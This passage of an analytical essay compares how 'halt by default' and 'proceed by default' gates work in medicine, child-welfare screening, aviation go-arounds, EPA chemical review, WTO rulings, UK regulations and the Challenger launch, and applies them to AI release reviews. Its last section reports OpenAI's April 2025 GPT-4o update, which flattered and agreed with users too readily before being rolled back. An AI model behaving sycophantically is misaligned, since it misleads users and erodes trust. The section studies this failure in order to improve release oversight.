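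A later trial made opting out harder. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) studied 562 patients with advanced cancer whose doctors had to justify cancelling the automatic order. Of these patients, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. The default also changed treatment, as 6% received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 16% under usual care. The trial did not include doctors who could cancel without giving a reason, so it did not measure the separate effect of requiring a justification.

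### How many tablets to prescribe

Prescription defaults have had more uneven effects. When a doctor prescribes an opioid painkiller, the software often fills in a number of tablets, which the doctor can change in a few keystrokes. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomised trial at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments, covering 21,331 prescriptions. A default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by only 7.6 percentage points.

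As in organ donation, the default changed little where most people would have chosen the same thing anyway. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* compared a site where few prescriptions had followed national recommendations with one where most already did. The new default had a clear effect only at the first site and mainly saved typing at the second. By the same reasoning, halting releases by default would change little at an AI company whose reviewers already stopped every doubtful release.

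Other studies mostly had similar results. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review, included eight studies of default opioid orders, six of which found that doctors prescribed less. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, examined an emergency department that removed its default of 20 tablets, so that staff had to enter a number themselves. Tablets per prescription fell by 15%, although some groups of staff did not change their prescribing. The study compared four months before the change with four months after it at a single hospital, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

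In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, surgeons said they read the default on the screen partly as a sign of what was appropriate. One trainee said of a widely used record system, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Whether that trust is sensible depends on where the number came from. *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) describes lowering the default after tonsil operations from 30 doses to 12, based on patients' reports of how much they had used. A surgeon who trusted the software would have followed the 30 as readily as the 12, though only the 12 was based on those reports.

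Doctors can also fail to act on a view they already hold. Clinicians at a hospital in Bristol intended to use less of a starch-based intravenous fluid. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013) report in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* that the hospital then removed starch from a template of commonly used fluids. Doctors could still prescribe it elsewhere in the system, but average use fell from 480 ml per patient per month to 21 ml. Medical opinion may have continued to turn against starch during the four-year study, so the template change probably did not cause the whole drop.

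### Screeners who overrode a score

Screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to predict outcomes for a child and scored the risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Investigation then became the default, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

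*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that, despite the name, screeners sent only 66% of the marked cases for investigation, so they and their supervisors overrode the default about a third of the time. The tool still had some influence. Among cases risky enough to deserve the mark, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards.

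The county investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the change, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more. If screeners had followed the default and accepted every marked case, they would have had to turn away others that they may have found more worrying.

A fault in the tool then created an unplanned test of whether screeners overrode it in the right cases. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. Screeners investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked cases. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest.

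The mistaken marks may still have swayed some decisions, since 57% is well above the usual 45%. But most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so many of these cases were probably serious enough to investigate anyway. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, which doesn't establish whether the child was in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners caught the errors because they knew what the caller had reported and could open the original records, including the family history that the tool was miscounting. The screeners had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and the researchers do not know whether people hired later would do as well.

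A release reviewer needs a similar second source. The reviewer with the odd chemistry answers can read the conversations behind the summary score and form her own view. Her colleague suspects that the model recognised it was being tested. If he is right, the fault affects all the evidence in the file, so he has no reliable second source there.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines require an approach to be "stable" by a set height above the airport, often 1,000 feet. The aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and wheels set for landing. Otherwise, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

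Crews go around on only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation. Curtis's *Go Around Decision Making* lists rates of 3% from the manufacturer Airbus, 4% from audits in which observers ride in the cockpit, and 3% from American flight data. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) also reports 3% in American records from 2015 to 2018.

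The same American records show that about 97% of approaches are stable. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 300 are unstable, and crews go around in 9 of those and land in the other 291. The policy requires a go-around only when an approach is unstable, and in those cases crews break it 97% of the time. A manager who measured compliance across all approaches would miss this, because the overall rate is about 97%. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting every release that met its written conditions as evidence that the gate works. It would learn more from whether it held back the models that fell short of those conditions.

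The working default in the cockpit is to land, partly because an aircraft on approach keeps descending unless somebody acts, while the written rule requires an abrupt change of plan. But a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews go around in nearly 100% of unstable approaches, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between airlines. Pilots at all of them face the same physics and have equally little time, so the differences probably come at least partly from what each airline treats as normal.

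### Why the written rule loses

Fear of punishment for going around does not seem to be the main cause. Blajev and Curtis report a survey that divided 2,340 pilots into four groups by recent experience. In each group, only 3% to 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for go-arounds, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Official incentives, where they existed, mostly favoured the rule.

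Pilots describing an unstable landing remembered much less danger than those describing a go-around. The researchers took pilots who had experienced both and chose at random which one each should describe. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the approach had seemed, those describing a go-around averaged 4.20 and those describing a landing averaged 2.36. Because the choice was random, differences between cautious and bold pilots cannot explain the gap. However, the approaches differed somewhat, and a landing that ended safely may seem less dangerous in memory. The pilots describing a landing tended to agree that they should have decided differently, so they were not simply defending themselves.

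Colleagues mattered too. Across the survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Pilots who landed were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about challenging a colleague or being challenged. If a co-pilot says nothing, the captain can assume that everything is acceptable, and the same can happen when doubters stay silent in a release meeting.

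Pilots may also be right that the rule is sometimes too strict. Many of those who landed considered the criteria unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis partly agree. They recommend criteria that exclude very low-risk approaches, because going around is also risky. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. A pilot who is slightly fast over a long, dry runway could reasonably judge that landing is safer.

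This defence does not cover the worst cases. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that even when an approach was egregiously unstable, crews went around only 16% of the time. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), reports that an approach continued while unstable is 80 to 100 times as likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard landing, a landing too far along the runway or a tail strike. Bad weather may contribute to both the instability and the bad landing, so the ratio probably overstates what a go-around would prevent. The regulator still wants crews to continue only if they can identify a specific hazard that would make going around more dangerous.

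Because most unstable approaches end well, pilots learn from experience that they can continue them. Suppose, using invented rates, that a pilot makes 300 landings a year, that 3% of them follow unstable approaches, and that one in 1,000 of those unstable landings causes damage. The pilot would make nine unstable landings a year and could expect to wait about 110 years for the first damaging one. In the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025), the bureau's director of transport safety said that the run of uneventful landings "reinforces bad practice".

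The flight in that report shows how a crew can give up a rule in small steps. In February 2025 an aircraft with 49 passengers was descending towards Darwin in cloud. At 1,000 feet it was too high, too fast and descending too quickly, but the crew could now see the runway and wrongly believed this allowed them to continue to 500 feet. At 500 feet they judged the approach stable, although they were still too fast and had the wrong flap setting. They corrected the flaps and landed without incident. The airline's procedures had been unclear about when the lower height applied, and the airline later clarified them.

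Managers did little to correct the drift, partly because many did not know about it. In a separate survey of 128 airline managers, only 34 were willing to estimate the industry's rate of compliance with go-around policies, and their average estimate was 20%. Policy usually required a go-around for a single breach of the criteria. But many airlines' monitoring software reported an approach only if it broke more than one criterion, so crews could reasonably conclude that nobody minded the smaller breaches.

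### What carries over to a release review

The go-around evidence is the most relevant to AI because the gates that stop a release by default are mainly those that AI companies apply to themselves. Airline crews also apply their rule to themselves, with the runway in sight, and most of them land anyway when the written rule requires them to go around.

A release panel could give way in small steps, as the crew at Darwin did. Suppose the company's rule requires every safety test to be complete before launch. On day eight, the panel accepts that one test is unfinished because two days remain. On day ten, the test is still unfinished, but every other result is good and customers expect the model in the morning, so the panel approves the launch. If the launch goes well, the next panel will remember that skipping a test did no harm.

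The table compares the three closest cases with the hypothetical ten-day review, assuming its gate defaults to halt. The entries for the review are assumptions, not measurements.

| | Palliative care orders | Hotline screening | Unstable approaches | AI release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | One patient's care | A child's safety | The lives of everyone aboard, including the crew | Possible harm to many people outside the company |
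| Time | Early in a hospital stay | Enough to consult records | About a minute | Ten days |
| Repetition | Routine | Routine | Landings are routine, unstable ones uncommon | Perhaps a few major models a year |
| Feedback | The patient's progress | A home visit, if the county investigates | Immediate and usually reassuring | Slow, and often missing |
| Cost of departing from the written default | Cancelling an order | Getting a supervisor's approval | Little, since landing is the easier course | Signing an approval |
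| Share who departed | 10% | About 34% | About 97% | Unknown |

What people had to do to follow the default seems to explain the last row better than official obstacles to departing from it. Doctors could easily cancel an order but seldom did, while screeners needed permission to depart from the default and got it in a third of cases. Following the default often saved doctors work, but it used up scarce investigations for screeners and required pilots to break off a landing that was nearly over. This is a conjecture from only three cases, but it suggests that a default halt will be hard to maintain if every halt means a cancelled launch and weeks of extra tests.

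Pilots are on board the aircraft they land, yet expertise and personal danger are not enough to make them follow this protective rule. Release reviewers usually face no such danger. Their criteria are also often vaguer than a speed or a height, which makes it easier to decide that a model has met them.

Reviewers probably also get less feedback than pilots do. They may never hear about harm from a model they approved, whereas a pilot at least feels a hard landing.

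The comparison with pilots is much weaker on time. A crew has about a minute, often with a heavy workload, whereas reviewers can reread a file, consult each other and sleep on the decision. The doctors are a better guide here because they followed their default without a pilot's time pressure. The comparison with pilots is also weak on repetition. A pilot can build a habit over thousands of landings, but a panel that sees four major models a year has much less chance to do so, unless it adopts the company's established practice of launching on schedule.

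Halting a release is also safer than going around. A crew can have a good safety reason to land from a slightly unstable approach, because going around might damage the aircraft. Delaying a model may disappoint customers and deprive people of something useful, but it rarely creates physical danger. Reviewers who ignored a written halt would therefore usually have less excuse than pilots who land anyway, though their commercial motive would probably be stronger.

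For these reasons, the 97% is not a forecast for AI companies. Engineers can also lock a model's release until all the required approvals are in, whereas a flight crew cannot pause a landing approach while it decides. The lock would prevent a launch from going ahead through inaction alone, but a tired reviewer could still sign on day ten because everyone expected her to.

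## What happened when a gate's default was reversed

The doctors, screeners and pilots each worked under one written default, so we cannot tell from their records what they would have done under the opposite one. A few institutions have made the same kind of decision under both defaults. American regulators once had to object to keep a new chemical off the market, and now have to clear it before it can be sold. Trade diplomats made it much harder to block a ruling. The British Parliament uses both defaults side by side. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers came to believe the usual rule no longer applied to them.

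### New chemicals in the United States

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Until June 2016, it could start production 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors. Congress then reversed the default, so a company must now wait until the agency has made a finding on the chemical's risk and imposed any restrictions the finding requires. If the agency misses its deadline, the U.S. Code requires it to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

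EPA restricted a far larger share of new chemicals after the reform. *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 ordinary notices since 1979 and 1,729 consent orders, which limit how a company may make or use a chemical. The orders equal about 4% of the notices. *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that EPA completed 2,267 reviews between the reform and April 2025 and restricted or blocked 1,024 chemicals, or 45%.

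The two percentages exaggerate the effect of the default, because the agency was already intervening fairly often under the old one. Before 2016, it also used rules that required companies to notify it before putting a chemical to a new use, and some companies withdrew their notices when they saw it was about to act. From 2013 to 2015, orders and these rules together equalled about 26% of notices, and withdrawals another 9%.

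Congress also changed the test the agency applies to chemicals. The agency may no longer weigh a chemical's risks against the cost of restricting it, and it must issue an order whenever it has too little information to judge the chemical. This second requirement probably led to some of the extra restrictions, because it made a reviewer's uncertainty a reason to act. A similar rule for AI would help a reviewer who needs several weeks to find out whether a model recognised its tests, under either default.

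Few of the new restrictions kept a chemical off the market. Only 23 of the 2,267 reviews ended with an order banning the chemical or requiring more testing before sale, and a court later threw out nine of those orders. Not every chemical that passed under the old rule reached the market either. Companies reported starting production of only about a third of the chemicals they had submitted for review.

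### The same law under different officials

EPA's strictness has varied a great deal since 2016, although the law stayed the same. The table uses the agency's figures for fiscal years, which start in October, and leaves out withdrawn cases. The last column covers exemptions, mostly for chemicals made in small amounts. Until the end of 2024, a company could proceed under an exemption if EPA didn't answer within 30 days, so the default for exemptions was still to proceed.

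| Fiscal year | New chemicals restricted or blocked (default halt) | Exemptions denied (default proceed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78% | 20% |
| 2018 | 78% | 2% |
| 2019 | 23% | 0% |
| 2020 | 34% | 1% |
| 2021 | 42% | 19% |
| 2022 | 71% | 43% |
| 2023 | 81% | 23% |
| 2024 | 78% | 8% |

The share fell in 2019, under the first Trump administration. *Reversing New Chemicals Program a Priority*, a critic's account, attributes the fall to policies that the chemical industry obtained from the agency's head, Scott Pruitt. One limited safety reviews to the uses a company intended, leaving out other foreseeable uses. The share rose again under the Biden administration.

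Industry sees the high figures as the problem. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* summarises March 2026 testimony by the law firm's own chemist, Richard Engler, on behalf of an industry coalition. Engler said vague wording in the law had led the agency to restrict even biodegradable substances on its own list of safer ingredients.

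Exemption denials varied almost as much as restrictions did. They rose from none in 2019 to 43% in 2022, even though officials could have let those chemicals through by doing nothing. Part of the rise probably reflects a 2021 policy that denied exemptions to PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals. Officials who wanted to depart from the default evidently did so, whether it was to proceed or to halt.

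The agency has since reversed the exemption default too. Beveridge & Diamond's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that under the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company needs explicit approval even after the 30 days have passed. In the six months to April 2025, the agency denied 10% of exemptions, close to the previous year's 8%. But the new rule covered only part of that period, so the comparison is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

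### Reviews that outlast their deadline

The reform had a clearer effect on delay. From 2017 to 2021, the agency finished 3% to 14% of ordinary reviews within 90 days each year, according to GAO, and more than half took over 180 days. Under the old rule, most companies whose reviews ran past 90 days could have started production on day 91.

The agency rarely misses a deadline formally, because in almost every late case the company has agreed to a "voluntary suspension", which stops the 90-day clock. The agency found only 22 late cases in six years without one. The law also allows a formal extension of up to 90 days, but the agency must publish its reasons, which a court can review. The agency had used that power only once. Companies probably agree to suspensions because the agency must restrict a chemical if it has to decide without enough information. An AI developer facing a similar choice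 might also prefer a suspension, and a 30-day review could then last much longer without breaking any rules.

The main cause of the delays seems to be the increased workload. Before 2016, the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from review. It now has to make one on every submission, but EPA (2022) told Congress that the programme's funding had stayed largely unchanged. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health specialists, whose work is essential to a review. In fiscal years 2021 to 2024, the agency received 858 valid notices and completed 692.

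The result is a long queue, which Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Companies cause some of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, 136 were waiting for companies to supply information or sign an order.

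Reviews of genetically modified microbes show that a default halt need not be slow. The same law applies to them, yet the agency finished between 73% and 97% of these reviews on time each year from 2017 to 2021. It completed no more than 40 a year and restricted only one microbe in that period. Reviews of the most capable AI models would also be few, but would probably be much harder.

Companies also propose fewer chemicals now. Ordinary notices fell from an average of 628 a year in 2013–2015 to 176 in 2022–2024. Industry groups told GAO that delays hamper innovation and can keep older, more dangerous chemicals in use. The steepest fall, from 371 notices to 178, came in fiscal 2019. That was the agency's most lenient year, so fear of restrictions probably didn't cause the drop. Delays were already long by then, but a new fee schedule also took effect at the start of that year. These figures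 don't measure how much illness or pollution the reform prevented.

### Pressure to reverse the rule again

Congress kept funding roughly level for six years, although a shortage of reviewers under a default halt might lead industry to lobby for more of them. Industry has also pushed to change the rule. A January 2026 draft House bill, which Bergeson & Campbell describe, would have limited voluntary suspensions and made it optional for the agency to restrict a chemical after finding a risk. It would also have required the agency's head to issue a personal statement for every late review.

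The Senate's draft would have given familiar chemicals a faster review than new or riskier ones, a senator explained at a hearing (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2026). Senator Alex Padilla worried that the draft would let chemicals through when an understaffed agency missed a deadline. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, compared that outcome to the 1976 law and said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. Bergeson & Campbell replied that the draft would let chemicals through after a missed deadline only under one special pathway.

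As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but will probably not make more substantive changes.

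### Trade rulings and the judges who hear appeals

Governments made rulings in trade disputes harder to block when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT in 1995. Under the GATT, the agreement that had governed much of world trade since 1948, a country could ask a panel to rule on its complaint against another, but the ruling took effect only if all members agreed to adopt it. The *Introduction* to *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* points out that this let the losing country block the ruling.

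Countries did use this veto. *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that in June 1989 the United States blocked a ruling against its patent procedures for the fifth time. The United States let the ruling through that November, so the veto delayed it by several months. The GATT resolved many other disputes reasonably well, perhaps because a country that blocked every ruling could expect others to do the same.

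Under the WTO, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Rejection would therefore require the winning country to oppose a ruling in its own favor, and members have never rejected a report this way.

Under both systems, members adopted a ruling if everyone stayed silent. GATT required unanimity, but trade diplomats treat a decision as unanimous if nobody present objects. The reform raised the number of countries that had to object to block a ruling from one to all of them. It is therefore better evidence about how the number of objections required affects a gate's decisions than about people's tendency to do nothing.

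Countries brought many more disputes after the change. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) covers 207 disputes from 1948 to 1989, about five a year. A paper from the WTO's later negotiations counted 295 formal requests for consultations by June 2003, about 35 a year. Members had adopted 89 reports by then, 77 of which found at least one violation. Removing the veto may have made complaints more worthwhile, but the WTO also had more members than the GATT, and its rules covered new subjects such as services and patents.

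Governments knew they were taking a risk and, as Hudec notes in *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, scheduled a review of the whole procedure after its first four years. The most serious trouble came much later and elsewhere.

A country that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Appointing a judge still requires the agreement of all WTO members, as adopting a ruling did under the GATT. The United States, which complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 only one judge remained. A losing country could then prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case. In effect, losing countries had their veto back, although some members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration among themselves instead.

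An AI company could protect its release rule and overlook a similar weakness. Suppose a release needs the approval of an independent safety reviewer, and the chief executive must approve each appointment to that post. When the reviewer leaves, the chief executive can delay approving a successor. If the rule allows releases while the post is vacant, the company can release systems without a reviewer's approval, even though no one has changed the gate's default.

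### Regulations in the British Parliament

British ministers make most of Britain's detailed regulations under powers granted by Parliament. Under the negative procedure, a regulation takes effect unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, it needs approval, normally from both Houses. The first procedure is close to a default of proceeding, and the second is close to a default of halting.

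Parliament hardly ever rejects a regulation under either procedure. The House of Commons annulled an order on paraffin prices in October 1979, then rejected no other regulation of either kind for at least 45 years. The House of Lords has rejected a handful. On one day in February 2000, it voted down two sets of rules for London's first mayoral election, one under each procedure, in a dispute over free postage for candidates. The default made no difference to the result once enough members cared.

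This counts against a strong default effect, though only for decisions like these. A government with a majority in the Commons can expect to win almost any vote, so the default can rarely change the outcome. Ministers may also withdraw a regulation if they expect to lose the vote. The affirmative procedure usually applies to more important or controversial regulations, which Parliament would probably reject more often if the procedures made no difference.

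The procedures do differ in who has to arrange a debate. Ministers must arrange one for an affirmative regulation, while opponents of a negative regulation have to ask for one, and the 40 days can run out before they get it because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. The affirmative procedure therefore guarantees members a chance to ask questions, even though they almost always approve the regulation. In October 2015, the Lords used such a vote to refuse approval of cuts to tax credits until the government met certain conditions. The government dropped the cuts a month later.

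### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA's written procedure made a halt the default for shuttle launches. Before each flight, contractors had to certify that their equipment was ready. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had done so for Challenger by mid-January 1986.

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch if the booster joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the data did not support this limit, partly because hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73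 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, asked Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, why he had changed his mind. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol had been unable to do so. The engineer Roger Boisjoly also testified that this reversed the usual burden of proof, because in earlier reviews the contractor had to show that a flight was safe.

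The Marshall managers denied reversing anything. They said they had questioned the engineers' data as they always did, and one of them had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* gives the managers' account some support. Vaughan found that NASA routinely demanded hard data for any recommendation and challenged weak arguments. The engineers had met such challenges before, but this was the first time Thiokol had formally recommended against a launch. On this reading, NASA applied its usual standard of evidence, and it felt like a reversal because the engineers were now arguing against a launch.

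Both accounts can be true. If managers demand the same proof for "launch" and "do not launch", and the data are too thin to prove either, the existing plan goes ahead. By 27 January, the plan was to launch, because the contractors had already signed their approval. That ended the default halt, so when anyone raised new doubts, the default was in practice to proceed. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which matters because the witnesses were speaking after a disaster and both sides had reason to shift the blame.

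NASA asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing, but requiring a second signature did not restore the protection. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a manager in Utah signed instead. A release gate could fail in the same way if reviewers approve a model on day six and a colleague finds the odd chemistry answers on day nine. To keep halting as the default, the AI company would have to treat the earlier approval as void once someone reports relevant new evidence.

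### What a reversal changes

The four cases differ in how completely the default changed and in what else was different. The Parliament row compares two procedures in use at the same time.

| Case | One rule | The other rule | Main difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Production may start after 90 days | The chemical waits for a finding | Longer reviews and more restrictions | Legal test, fees and workload |
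| Trade rulings | One country can block | Only all countries together can block | Losers could no longer veto a ruling directly | More members and subjects |
| UK regulations | In force unless annulled | Needs a vote | A guaranteed debate, but hardly any rejections | Importance of the regulations |
| Challenger | Contractor shows the flight is safe | Engineers feel they must show it is unsafe | Advice changed in one evening | Customer pressure and thin data |

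The most predictable result is delay, and the default determines whether companies or the public bear it. Chemical companies now have to wait for the regulator, whereas before 2016 the public could be exposed to a chemical before anyone had studied it closely. OpenAI has proposed letting AI models proceed once the deadline for a government evaluation passes. If Congress instead required them to wait for the evaluation, developers would probably wait longer than the law intended unless Congress also funded enough evaluators.

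The default also determines who has to do the work. The EPA's reviewers could once stop reviewing a chemical without recording a finding, and now they have to defend a conclusion on every chemical. This makes their reasoning easier to check but leaves less time for the chemicals that worry them most.

After a default is reversed, people tend to fight over whatever the new rule leaves open. Chemical companies and regulators negotiate over when the review clock stops and which products qualify for an exemption, and trade diplomats fought over appointments once they could no longer block rulings. At an AI release gate, similar disputes would probably be about whether an update counts as a new model, when a review officially begins and who chooses the reviewers.

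Reversing the default has a much less predictable effect on how strict reviewers are. The share of new chemicals that the EPA restricted fell by 55 percentage points in one year, even though the default hadn't changed. A company that switched its gate to "halt until approved" might give a reviewer the weeks he needs to test a suspicion, but a new head of safety could still read his results and approve the release.

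## What recorded AI release decisions show

For a few AI releases, the public record shows what people at the company knew and what they decided. The best documented is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company launched even though some of its testers had told it they thought something was wrong with the model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update went through at the time. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, tested the model's safety, and tried it on a small number of users. Experienced model designers also held long conversations with it, which the company called "vibe checks". Failing some safety tests, mainly those about malicious users, could block a launch, but the company had no comparable rule for a model's personality.

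OpenAI's April update did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update on the testers' subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. By Sunday the company had accepted that something was wrong, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

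If OpenAI's account reflects how it discussed the decision, launching was the default. The company asked whether it had enough reason to withhold the update, so the testers had to justify a halt. Like the reviewer with the odd chemistry answers, they had an impression but no demonstrated failure. But OpenAI wrote the account a week after the launch, and the people discussing the launch may have put the question differently at the time.

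*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a more specific warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the new version had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test reports. But if the people deciding on the release had seen that discussion, they had more evidence than a vague feeling.

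### Default, numbers or commercial pressure

A second explanation for the launch is that OpenAI trusted measurements more than judgement. The company gave positive signals from trial users as its reason for going ahead. But it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so good scores on other tests did not address the testers' concern.

The user trial was not much of a check either, because many people enjoy flattery. OpenAI took users' approval as a sign that the model was fine, but it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped to make the model sycophantic.

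An invented example shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose one update in ten has a serious personality problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 31%. If trial users like 90% of the flawed updates, which flatter them, and 80% of the sound ones, their approval raises the chance to 33%. But a manager who assumes that users would like only 20% of flawed updates will think their approval has brought the chance back to the original 10%.

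Commercial pressure is a third explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, and that trial users of the new version were more likely to return daily. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That memo came six months after the launch, so it is weak evidence about the pressure in April.

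Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and, citing the *Financial Times*, to a large reduction in the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. With more time, OpenAI might have developed a test for sycophancy. But testers noticed and reported a problem without one, so a shortage of testing does not explain why the company still released the update.

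All of these explanations predict the April launch, but they would predict different decisions in other cases. If an update had poor test scores but satisfied the expert testers, a company that followed its default would launch it, while one that trusted numbers would hold it back. If an update scored well and satisfied the testers but made people use ChatGPT less, only commercial pressure would be a reason to stop it.

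The record contains a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI made many versions of the April update and kept only the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, so it could reject a version for a poor score. That supports the second explanation, although choosing the best of several versions is easier than launching none. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. This counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, unless OpenAI did not foresee that users would protest.

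The evidence most directly supports trust in numbers as the explanation, and the default of launching probably made that trust more harmful. When people must justify halting a launch, an impression they can't measure is easy to dismiss. If the launch had required the Model Behavior team's approval, the same impression could have stopped it. But if the same executives had decided under a default halt, they would probably have approved the update for the same reasons.

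OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is also hard to interpret. It restored the late March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Status quo bias would also explain why it gave up a three-day-old version and kept a month-old one. But the gains were a legitimate reason to keep the March version, and its sycophancy had caused less protest.

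### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch and to let concerns about personality, deception or reliability block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this policy, a tester's impression could have been a reason to stop a launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes, because it had published no technical details and arranged no independent check.

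OpenAI has since done more testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. The October 2025 *Addendum to the GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of tests for sensitive conversations, and the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described simulated long conversations that test for emotional reliance, among other problems.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also introduced alignment evaluations that could block wider use of the model by its own staff, and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards until it complied. Both measures make stopping the default, but their main purpose is to prevent the model from taking harmful or unauthorised actions, so a model that flatters its users could still pass the evaluations.

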